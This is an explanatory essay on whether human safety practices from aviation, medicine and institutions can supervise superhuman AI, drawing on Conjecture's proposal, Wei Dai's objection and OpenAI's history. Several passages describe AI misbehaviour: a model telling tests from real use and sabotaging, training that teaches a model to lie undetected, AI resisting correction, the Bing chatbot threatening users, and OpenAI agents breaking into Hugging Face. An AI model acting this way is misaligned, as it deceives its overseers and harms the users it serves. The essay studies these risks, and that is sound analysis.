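# Whether AI labs' safety practices can be trusted for systems more capable than people

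## The claim that people know how to build safe systems, and the objection to it

AI safety practice is the set of methods that companies and outside bodies use to keep AI from causing serious harm. It includes the tests a company runs on a model before release, the rules it writes for itself about when to hold a model back, the people and programs that monitor the model at work, and the outside assessors the company lets in. Nearly all of these methods resemble older ones. Aircraft makers test prototypes, drug regulators require trials, banks admit auditors, and employers supervise their staff. In each case, the people doing the checking have roughly the same ability as the people being checked. Even an auditor who is less clever than the accountant can follow the accountant's books.

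Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building one, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the company rewards the model for successful behaviour. Neither stage produces a design that engineers can read line by line, so they find out what the model can do largely by trying it. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Mistakes matter more once a company turns a model into an agent, which completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using the internet.

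Several companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the safeguards they will have in place at each level of model capability. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. These frameworks are hard to apply to a superhuman system, meaning one whose work in some field skilled people can no longer reliably match or check. People have never supervised such a system in a field where mistakes could be catastrophic, and they disagree about how much their experience with ordinary machines and institutions would help. This disagreement came up in a short exchange on the forum LessWrong in 2023.

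### A proposal to stay within human ability

The exchange began in 2023, when the London start-up Conjecture published a research proposal called *Cognitive Emulation*. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded the company the year before. Most of the field was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do, and then align it. Conjecture proposed the easier goal of building systems whose abilities their makers could predict and limit in advance.

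Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works although nobody knows why. Modern machine learning consists mostly of Magic, and developers usually gain new abilities by adding more of it. Conjecture instead wanted engineers to build a system from parts whose reasoning a person can follow, use opaque parts only where they had to, and record where those parts were. The system would emulate the steps of human thought rather than copy neurons. Such a program would play chess well for the same reasons that people do. It could run on a neural network or conventional code, as long as its output matched what a human mind would logically do and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background.

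Conjecture's practical test was that any scheme that employs people should work in much the same way if these systems replace the people. If it does not, Conjecture wrote, the engineers have probably built a slightly fancier unaligned AGI.

Conjecture says in its proposal that people have "a lot of experience and knowledge" when it comes to making systems that are safe and do good on the whole, as long as those systems stay within the range of human capabilities. It then warns that ordinary laws and regulations will not work for AGI, because nobody can ensure that an AGI will respect the limits on capability that lawmakers tacitly assumed. A footnote extends the point to emotional, cultural and self-preservational limits. Fraud law, for example, works to the extent it does because a fraudster can run only so many frauds at once, fears prison, and leaves traces that a detective of similar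 ability can read.

Conjecture expected that the experience would not carry over to superhuman systems, which was its reason for staying below the line. It denied that humans are "inherently aligned", and did not expect a human mind to stay safe through a hundred thousand years of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do further research. The advantage it saw was familiarity, since people know roughly under which conditions human minds behave tolerably and how bad things get when they do not. Conjecture also conceded that a malicious or negligent user could still do great damage with an emulation, and that this route to AGI was slower than the usual one.

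In July 2023, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* turned the idea into a list of things to avoid: unlimited scaling, autonomous agents and swarms of them, large black boxes, and training a system end to end by a process its makers do not understand. A person would stay in the loop. The company believed there was no safe way to make autonomous black-box systems superintelligent, and accepted that its own systems would be weaker.

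### Wei Dai's objection and the answers to it

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objected in the comments under *Cognitive Emulation* that people do not know how to build safe systems even at the human level, and that this is a major reason for the present trouble. He cited the AI industry as evidence. Nobody seems to know, he argued, how to build a corporation or an economy whose most powerful leaders do not act like film villains and race for AI to make a competitor "dance" (an allusion to a remark that Microsoft's chief executive had just made about Google). He added that organisations that say their purpose is AGI safety are racing too, and that they hand their systems to others, including Microsoft, with little or no control over how they are used.

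Wei Dai then quoted Conjecture's explanation that it would share few technical details because most other actors were racing towards the most powerful and general AI they could build. He asked how that fitted with the claim to know how to make things safe.

This is thin evidence about humanity's record, since it covers one young industry at one moment. But it does point to a weakness in Conjecture's claim. A safe industry needs sound engineering, and it also needs someone to get owners and managers to pay for that engineering when a rival isn't paying. If people can't do this, they lack a good part of the knowledge Conjecture had in mind.

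Another commenter offered a mild defence. Food companies do not routinely and knowingly put poison in food, and medicine now seems to do more good than harm. Both are big improvements on Victorian times, so the commenter thought people might be "a tiny bit better at it" than they were, but was not convinced that this helps with AI.

A further reply listed counterexamples:

- food companies add sesame, an allergen, to products so that nobody can hold them responsible for failing to keep it out;
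- flour treatment, on this commenter's account, involves alloxan, a chemical that laboratories use to induce diabetes in animals;
- the weedkiller Roundup is "in nearly everything";
- the list of drugs that makers or regulators have withdrawn keeps growing.

These four examples vary widely in quality. The Roundup remark came with no figure for dose or harm, and evidence that a substance causes diabetes in a laboratory animal does not establish what traces of it in bread do to people. Every drug on the list harmed patients, but someone also noticed the harm and took the drug off the market. That kind of correction works only where the first harm is small enough to survive and the product can still be recalled. Sesame is the best example. A company that cannot cheaply guarantee that its food is free of sesame adds it on purpose and prints it on the label, which obeys the rule but leaves people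 with the allergy worse off. No regulator intended that result and it took no superhuman ability, so anyone who expects written rules to hold against a more inventive party has to account for it.

None of this establishes how good the record is. That would require accident and death rates for medicine and aviation over decades, and nobody in the thread produced any.

### The examples that readers asked for

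In March 2023, three readers who had spent a few hours on the proposal published *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* ("CoEm" was Conjecture's abbreviation for cognitive emulation). They cited Wei Dai's comment and asked for examples of what Conjecture said people knew about building beneficial and safe systems. Another reader guessed that the company meant institutions such as courts, governments, corporations and universities. The guess is telling because the proposal leaves open whether the "systems" are machines or institutions, and Wei Dai's criticism had been about institutions.

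Someone replying on Conjecture's behalf thanked the three and said the company had been collecting questions and planned to answer them in a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. A commenter later asked whether the answers were still coming, but no such post seems to have appeared. The July 2023 introduction restated the design without naming any past success. Leahy, then Conjecture's chief executive, discussed the proposal in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast episode whose topics included how feasible it is to build a system exactly as intelligent as a human.

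The closest thing to an answer came 21 months after the question, in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024). Leahy and Alfour named aviation and nuclear power as risky technologies that people had learned to manage, and pointed to bridges, flight control systems and reactor design. From software they picked a few durable ideas, including the 1969 relational model, a mathematical account of storing and retrieving structured data that still underlies most databases. But they wrote that humanity does not have a particularly good record of building complex software, and referred doubters to a database of security vulnerabilities. They said an account of what human cognition is and how to reproduce it would "have to wait for another day". In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down.

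The roadmap did add an explanation of where the good records came from. In most engineering, Leahy and Alfour argued, people can do only as much as they understand. They experiment with something small, learn how it works, and use that knowledge to build something large and reliable. Those who push past their understanding soon see the consequences, as alchemists did when they breathed in their own fumes or blew themselves up. AI has broken this link, because a developer can add data and computing power and get a more capable system while understanding it no better than the last one, or less well.

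Leahy and Alfour meant this as a call for the rigour of aircraft and reactor design, and they were optimistic about what such rigour could do. But the argument also weakens their own examples. If aviation became safe because nobody could build a much better aeroplane without understanding aeroplanes, its record is weak evidence about a technology whose capabilities can grow faster than people's understanding of it.

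### Three propositions

Much of the quarrel comes from packing several propositions into the one phrase about experience. It helps to write them out.

- *The record is good*: within the human range, people have learned to make dangerous technologies and powerful institutions tolerably safe.
- *The record carries over*: the methods behind that success will also work on systems that exceed human ability.
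- *The organisations will comply*: the companies building AI will do what those methods require, even when it costs them money or time.

Conjecture asserted that people have a good record of building safe systems. The commenter who brought up Victorian food agreed, with little enthusiasm, and Wei Dai disagreed. Conjecture did not think the record carries over to systems more capable than people. Wei Dai's comment does not address that question, since he thought the methods were already failing. Nobody in the exchange argued that the record carries over, but some companies act as if it does by training ever stronger models while relying on tests and supervision designed for weaker ones, whatever their researchers say about the need for new methods.

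The two sides disagreed less about compliance than their tone suggests. Wei Dai thought the organisations would not comply, and Conjecture thought the same of most of them, which is why it kept its technical details private. By late 2024 Leahy and Alfour were complaining that technology companies had fought and killed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers liable where AI caused more than 500 million dollars of damage. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as knowing how to build a safe system. If an engineer can design a safe reactor but no company will build it, Conjecture could say that people know how to build safe reactors, and Wei Dai could say that they do not. Conjecture has the stronger case on the narrow question of technique, but people living near a reactor care more about whether companies will build it safely, and there Wei Dai's case is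 stronger.

The right response also depends on this distinction. If only compliance is lacking, law, liability and outside inspection are the remedy, and other industries offer models for all three. But if the record of building safe systems does not apply to systems more capable than people, a company could follow every rule and still lose control of its system.

### Where the human range ends

Here, "human-capabilities regime" means the range of ability, speed and number of actors that people assumed when they set up existing laws, checks and forms of supervision. Ability gets most of the attention, but Conjecture's readers noticed speed and number at once. One asked, in a comment on *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, whether an AI of human-level capability that writes long texts in seconds, around the clock, is still within the range of human capabilities. Others imagined many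 copies of emulations running at high speed, like a small civilisation with thousands of years to plan.

Suppose a system has exactly the skill of a competent employee, but works a thousand times as fast and runs in a thousand copies. In one hour, the copies together do a million hours of work, or 500 working years at 2,000 hours a year. If a human reviewer can check work ten times as fast as an employee can do it, checking everything from that hour would take 100,000 hours, or 50 reviewers working for a year. A manager could check one piece in a thousand in 100 hours, but 99.9% of the work would go unchecked.

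Such a system is outside the regime, even if no single piece of its work is beyond a skilled person. A superhuman system in the strict sense is different because people cannot check even individual pieces of its work. Such a system also differs from a large company with thousands of employees of ordinary skill. Employees have different histories and make different mistakes. They can lose their careers or go to prison for wrongdoing, and occasionally one reports it to the police. A thousand copies of one model share its flaws, so a fault that gets past the checks once can get past them a thousand times, and nobody has yet worked out what could deter a copy as prison deters a person.

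Conjecture had a partial answer in its ban on swarms and its insistence on a person in the loop. But it also hoped the systems would vastly accelerate alignment research, and so help humanity through the dangerous period before anyone knows how to control something stronger. One critic argued that one can get a single human-level mind at human speed by hiring a person, while a thousand of them at a thousand times the speed would be a completely different AI system, with its own dangers. The same critic doubted that one such mind at normal speed could solve anything as hard as alignment. If that is right, the emulations become more useful only by exceeding the limits that were supposed to make them safe. Conjecture could reply that there are many options between one copy and a thousand, and that modest gains in speed under close supervision would still be worth having. However, nobody has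 shown at what speed or number of copies supervision would stop working.

Leahy acknowledged that the boundary would not hold by itself. In an interview in early 2023, he said he expected that an emulation could easily be made superhumanly intelligent by changing some variables, and that the safety argument would then fail, with fatal results. Even someone who understood the present system perfectly might not foresee this. The three readers compared the system to the brain of a two-year-old. A neuroscientist who understood that brain completely could say what the child can do now, but might not be able to say what the same person will do at thirty.

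Making a system think like a human does not guarantee that people can follow its reasoning. An amateur chess player in the LessWrong thread observed that his good moves come from an intuition he can train but cannot explain, and Conjecture itself counted much of human intuition as Magic. Another reader countered that engineers could read and edit an emulation's internal connections, wipe its memory, and run it through the same test thousands of times, none of which an employer can do to an employee. This gives the supervisor a real advantage that has no counterpart in the older industries.

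AI abilities do not improve evenly. Machines surpassed people at chess long ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger. Grandmasters cannot reliably check its choice of move, but they can check who won, because the rules of chess determine the winner whether or not anyone understands the moves. The program can also do nothing except play chess. Frontier models can do a much wider range of tasks, and their abilities vary across them. In seconds, they produce text and code that would take a person days, and they outdo specialists at some tasks while failing at others that an ordinary employee would manage.

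This unevenness complicates supervision. Most real work has no clear test of success like checkmate in chess, so somebody has to judge whether a medical argument or a large piece of software is any good. The same reviewer may be fully competent to judge a model's work in one field but not in another. Clumsy errors in the fields she knows can also make the model look more manageable than it is. No single overall score can show whether a model is within the human range. Assessors have to compare it with people field by field, and also consider how fast it works and how many copies are running.

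## How aviation and medicine became safer, and what that took

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that people can make a dangerous technology tolerably safe. According to Boeing figures cited in Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, fatal accidents fell during the first decade of jet travel from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported a rate of 0.11 for 2025. Boeing and ICAO count different sets of flights, but that comes nowhere near explaining a 300-fold drop.

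Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures the risk of flying by the number of boardings worldwide for each passenger killed. MIT News published his figures up to 2017, and *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024) added the latest ones, from his paper with Jan Reig Torra.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
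| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Accident figures for a single year are less informative than those for longer periods. ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash, Air India Flight 171, killed 260 people. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) leaves out that crash because an ICAO study group still listed its category as undetermined when the summary was published. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025 under its own rules. Over the longer term, the fatal accident rate Boeing reports was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in 2006–2015.

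### What produced the fall

Crashes must be investigated by someone with no stake in the findings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this. Congress set it up inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, then moved it out in 1974 because the department had its own operational and regulatory duties, and an honest investigation might find the department at fault. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, the board has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents. It can only recommend changes, but recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed.

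One of its reports concerns an engine that broke up on a Southwest Airlines flight in 2018, killing a passenger. Investigators traced the failure to a fan blade that cracked from metal fatigue after 32,636 cycles (roughly, flights). They compared it with a blade that had failed in 2016 after 38,152 cycles, and with 15 other cracked blades found in engines of the same model at about 33,000 cycles. Airlines then knew roughly when such blades crack, and could look for the cracks earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting work on superhuman AI, quote this report in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated", the part of the supplement that quotes it, presents the report as a model of how a serious profession behaves.

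Near misses can teach the same lessons as crashes without anyone dying, if people hear about them. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had had the same misunderstanding and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), the United pilots reported this to their company, but there was no way to share it with other airlines.

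The reporting system that followed in 1976 gives people a reason to admit mistakes. Pilots, mechanics and controllers send reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to discipline them. Two experts read each report within three days, and NASA removes the names before it publishes anything. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agrees not to fine the person reporting or suspend their certificate if the violation was inadvertent, they reported it within ten days, and their record was clean for the previous five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* gives a total of over 2 million reports so far.

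The FAA and the airlines later began to pool such reports with other data. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives the example of a cockpit device that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. It sometimes went off when there was no danger, and pilots were growing used to ignoring it. Analysts found the cause of the false alarms without needing a crash to investigate, and pilots then reported fewer of them.

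Before a new aircraft model can carry passengers, its maker must obtain a type certificate by showing, through analysis, ground tests and test flights, that the design meets the regulator's rules. Many of those rules exist because of earlier crashes. If a dangerous fault appears later, the regulator can ground every aircraft of that model. In 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's new 787 for three months after batteries overheated on two of the planes, although no one had died.

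It is hard to say how much each of these practices contributed. The FAA reports an 83% fall in fatality risk on American airlines between 1998 and 2008, and credits the joint FAA-industry safety team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports a 91% reduction in fatal loss-of-control accidents between the third and fourth generations of jets, and attributes it to software that stops pilots from flying outside safe limits. Both organisations are assessing their own work, and airlines that can afford new jets may also train their pilots better, which could explain some of the reduction Airbus reports.

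### Drug approval after thalidomide

In 1957 a West German company, Chemie Grünenthal, began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in 1961. Few of these babies were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. The law at the time let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, so thalidomide could have gone on sale in the United States if a less persistent reviewer had failed to respond.

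In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and to show in controlled trials that it worked, not only that it was safe. Trials usually grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds of patients and then to thousands, so that a harmful drug hurts few people before someone stops it. Companies must keep reporting harms after approval, because some appear only then. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

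Medicine's improvement is harder to measure than aviation's because medicine has no single number comparable to fatal accidents per million flights. But one great advantage of clinical trials is that next year's patients have much the same bodies as the patients in the trial.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA published its account of airline safety on 2 August 2018. On 29 October, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model that had entered service in May 2017.

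Boeing designed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, and the pressure led it to cut costs and keep to its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). It put larger engines on an aircraft whose first version dated from 1967. The engines tended to push the nose up in some extreme manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS because the FAA had let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual.

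The FAA certified the MAX by amending the 737's existing certificate, as it had for other derivatives, rather than certifying it as a new aircraft. Its review concentrated on what had changed, and Boeing employees did much of this work on the FAA's behalf under a long-standing delegation programme. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful. A panel of regulators from several countries later concluded that the FAA had not been fully aware of how the system had evolved.

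The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, blames the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence against the regulations, since a model that met them had crashed twice in five months.

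In December 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months.

The 737's good safety record came from earlier versions and from pilots who knew how those versions behaved. The MAX kept the name and much of the paperwork, but its most dangerous component, MCAS, was new to the 737. Boeing knew how to build MCAS properly, since the version on its military tanker compared two sensors. This is close to the situation Wei Dai described, in which the engineering exists but the organisation does not use it. It happened in an industry with an independent investigator, a strong regulator and sixty years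 of practice.

### What a clean record proves

The Boeing 737 MAX flew for 17 months before its first fatal crash. A short calculation shows how much reassurance such a record can offer.

After n trials of a system without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. This rule assumes that the trials are independent and that each fails with the same unknown probability p, so the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this rule to doctors' attention in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

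If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a new airliner completes 100,000 flights without a fatal accident, its true rate of fatal accidents could still be as high as 30 per million flights, about 270 times the worldwide rate that ICAO reported for 2025. To lower that upper limit to the worldwide rate, the airliner would have to make about 27 million flights without a fatal accident, more than two-thirds of the world's flights that year.

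Regulators ask for far more than this from critical systems. For a failure that would destroy an aircraft, the usual target is no more than one per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by the same rule would take 3 billion hours without a failure. By Boeing's count, all the world's commercial jets have flown just under 2 billion hours since 1959. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded that nobody can establish such reliability for software by testing it. Certifiers have to rely mostly on their understanding of the design.

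The calculation also assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same. If an engineer changes the software, n goes back to zero unless someone can show that the change makes no difference. Littlewood and Strigini thought that a good record with earlier, similar products could support only modest claims. They also pointed out that, even if nothing changes, a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running for as long again, if that record is the only evidence.

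If an AI company gives an agent 100,000 test tasks and sees no attempt at sabotage, the upper bound on the rate of attempts is 3 in 100,000. If customers then give the agent 10 million tasks a day, the test results are compatible with up to 300 attempts a day. The bound applies only if the customers' tasks resemble the test tasks, which they may not, and only until the company updates the model. It also fails if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. Aviation rarely has this problem, because a fan blade performs the same whether or not it is being inspected. The nearest parallel is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company programmed to reduce their emissions when they detected a test, and which passed official tests for years.

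### Two theories of safe organisations

Sociologists and political scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether good management can prevent disasters in complex technologies. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems it cannot. He started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open, an indicator light led the operators to think it was closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Each was a small fault or a reasonable mistake, but in combination they caused the disaster.

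Perrow expected serious accidents sooner or later, however careful the staff, in any system with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. It is tightly coupled when one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a failure in one department seldom causes another to fail, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

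Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this. Air traffic control centres and US Navy aircraft carriers do dangerous work at high speed and have few catastrophes. The researchers found that these organisations train constantly, keep spare people and equipment, let whoever knows most make the decision in an emergency, and take small errors seriously. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe tell the story of a seaman who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne planes to land elsewhere until the tool was found, and the seaman was commended the next day.

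Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The armed forces had many of the features that the Berkeley group admired, and no weapon ever detonated by accident. But Sagan found many close calls, and his conclusion was closer to Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm, itself a safety device. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault caused the alarm to sound as the signal to launch nuclear-armed interceptors, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

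Perrow's theory suggests that the worst failures at AI labs will come from combinations of agents, tools, access permissions and monitoring programs that each work more or less as designed. Running more and faster agents should make these failures more likely, and another layer of automated monitoring might prevent one kind of accident while causing another. The high-reliability school would expect a lab to have a much better safety record if it rewards staff for reporting anything odd, keeps spare staff and lets a junior engineer halt a training run.

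The optimistic theory depends on conditions that AI labs barely meet, though. The organisations the Berkeley group studied knew their technology well and changed it slowly. Their members agreed on what counted as a disaster, and the aircraft carriers among them faced no commercial pressure to work faster than a rival. An AI lab replaces its main product every few months and often learns what the new one can do only after building it. Good habits would surely help such a lab, but neither theory gives much reason to expect a safety record as good as that of a carrier's flight deck.

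### Whether superhuman AI allows a second try

Aviation became safer mostly because people learned from failures. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents to commercial jets since 1959, in which 30,434 people on board died. After each one, everyone else was still alive, and investigators could examine the wreckage without interference from other aircraft. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with superhuman AI, people "can't learn by trial and error this time".

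In outline, they argue (more fully in the book) that an AI system much more capable than people, and with the wrong aims, could stop its makers from correcting it and might kill everyone. Developers can therefore experiment freely only on systems too weak to do so. At some point developers must apply methods that worked on a weak system to one that is strong enough, and if the methods fail, nobody gets to try again. Success with the weak system is limited evidence about the strong one, because only the strong one could stop its makers from correcting it.

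People have sometimes got something dangerous right on the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided he would quit if the risk was above 3 in a million. The physicists could calculate the probability because they understood the physics. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers have no comparable understanding of the systems they train.

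Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that some failures would be final, but argued that people can learn useful things before then. AI capability has so far grown in steps, and each generation of models has failed in ways that did little lasting damage. A model that is barely able to attempt deception will probably do it badly and get caught, and researchers can then study how the deception arose and test remedies. On this view, incidents such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, may serve as AI's near misses.

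Christiano is right that learning can start before the critical moment, but aviation's history suggests that a lot has to go right for that learning to prevent a disaster. The United crew's near miss in 1974 was a clear warning, but news of it did not spread, and 92 people died when another plane hit the same mountain for the same reason. The MAX flew for 17 months without any warning that anyone acted on. Its first crash was then ample warning, five months before the second.

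A further difficulty arises only with systems that can model their supervisors. Suppose a company catches a model lying and trains it until the lying stops. The training may have made the model honest, or it may have taught the model to lie only when nobody is likely to notice. The two outcomes look alike in ordinary tests, and a more capable model would be better at lying undetected. Fixing a small failure could therefore mislead the people who fix it, because the fix removes the evidence but perhaps not the cause. Researchers might still tell the outcomes apart by examining the model's internal workings or by setting traps that it does not recognise, so this difficulty is a reason to doubt that labs can learn from such failures, but it does not prove that they can't.

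At some point, AI companies will move from systems that people can correct to systems that they perhaps cannot, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can fully test that step in advance. The companies partly control how large the step is. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, and the company studies it thoroughly before building the next, experience with one model is decent evidence about its successor. Such study takes time. The FAA needed 20 months to return the 737 MAX to service, even though the main fault lay in one piece of software that engineers had written and could read line by line. An AI company cannot read its frontier models that way, and it now releases several of them in the same amount of time.

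## OpenAI from 2015 to 2025: a lab founded for safety, under competition

A company that takes the time to study each model thoroughly may lose ground to one that doesn't. Wei Dai complained in 2023 that organisations founded for AI safety race anyway. The main evidence is OpenAI, which began as a charity in 2015. A little over seven years later, it had a $10 billion deal with Microsoft and the best-known product in the industry, ChatGPT.

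Some of what outsiders know about those years comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought in 2024. The witnesses spoke under oath, but Musk runs a rival company, xAI, and several witnesses worked for one side or had fallen out with the other. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. ABC News reported that the judge had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

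### A charity that needed money

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit whose research would be free from financial obligations. Its founders wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, Greg Brockman was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever directed the research. Donors had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Conn (2015) reposted the announcement the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. In that copy, the founders wanted AI spread as widely "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website doesn't include the word "safely".

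By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes one plan that would have given Musk a majority stake and four of twelve board seats, with one each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. So competition with Google changed OpenAI's plans five years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell.

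OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, puts the company's duty to humanity first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety, so it said that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

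In its charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it if the rival shared OpenAI's values, cared enough about safety and was close enough to success. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival met these conditions, and it left the terms to case-by-case agreements. In the same charter, it committed itself to staying at the cutting edge, because it thought that advocacy alone would achieve too little. So it had to compete hard until it judged that a rival was close enough to success, and the two companies would probably disagree about that. The obvious candidate for help was Anthropic, which a group of former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise for Anthropic or anyone else.

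In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the charity's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, presented the cap as a safety device that would remove the incentive to seek unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". But a cap changes an investor's incentives only when profits get near it. One of the first investors who put in $10 million would keep gaining from faster growth until the stake had paid out $1 billion.

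Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had brought its total to $13 billion by 2023. It also supplied the data centres where OpenAI trained its models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in the Musk case that the investment was a "calculated risk", according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He may well have been right that a charity could not have stayed at the frontier, but that would not show that OpenAI had to stay there to make AI safe.

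### ChatGPT, Bing and the testing of GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a board member, later testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released it without communicating with them. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony and notes that she now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

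On 7 February 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot built on a newer OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing. Google had announced a rival chatbot the day before. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the technology news site The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Within days, the Bing chatbot had threatened some of its users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. In response, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges.

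Nobody came to serious harm, but the launch supports Wei Dai's point that OpenAI gave powerful systems to a partner it could not fully control. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, a second-hand summary of the testimony, gives another example. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, testified that Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's internal safety board reviewed it.

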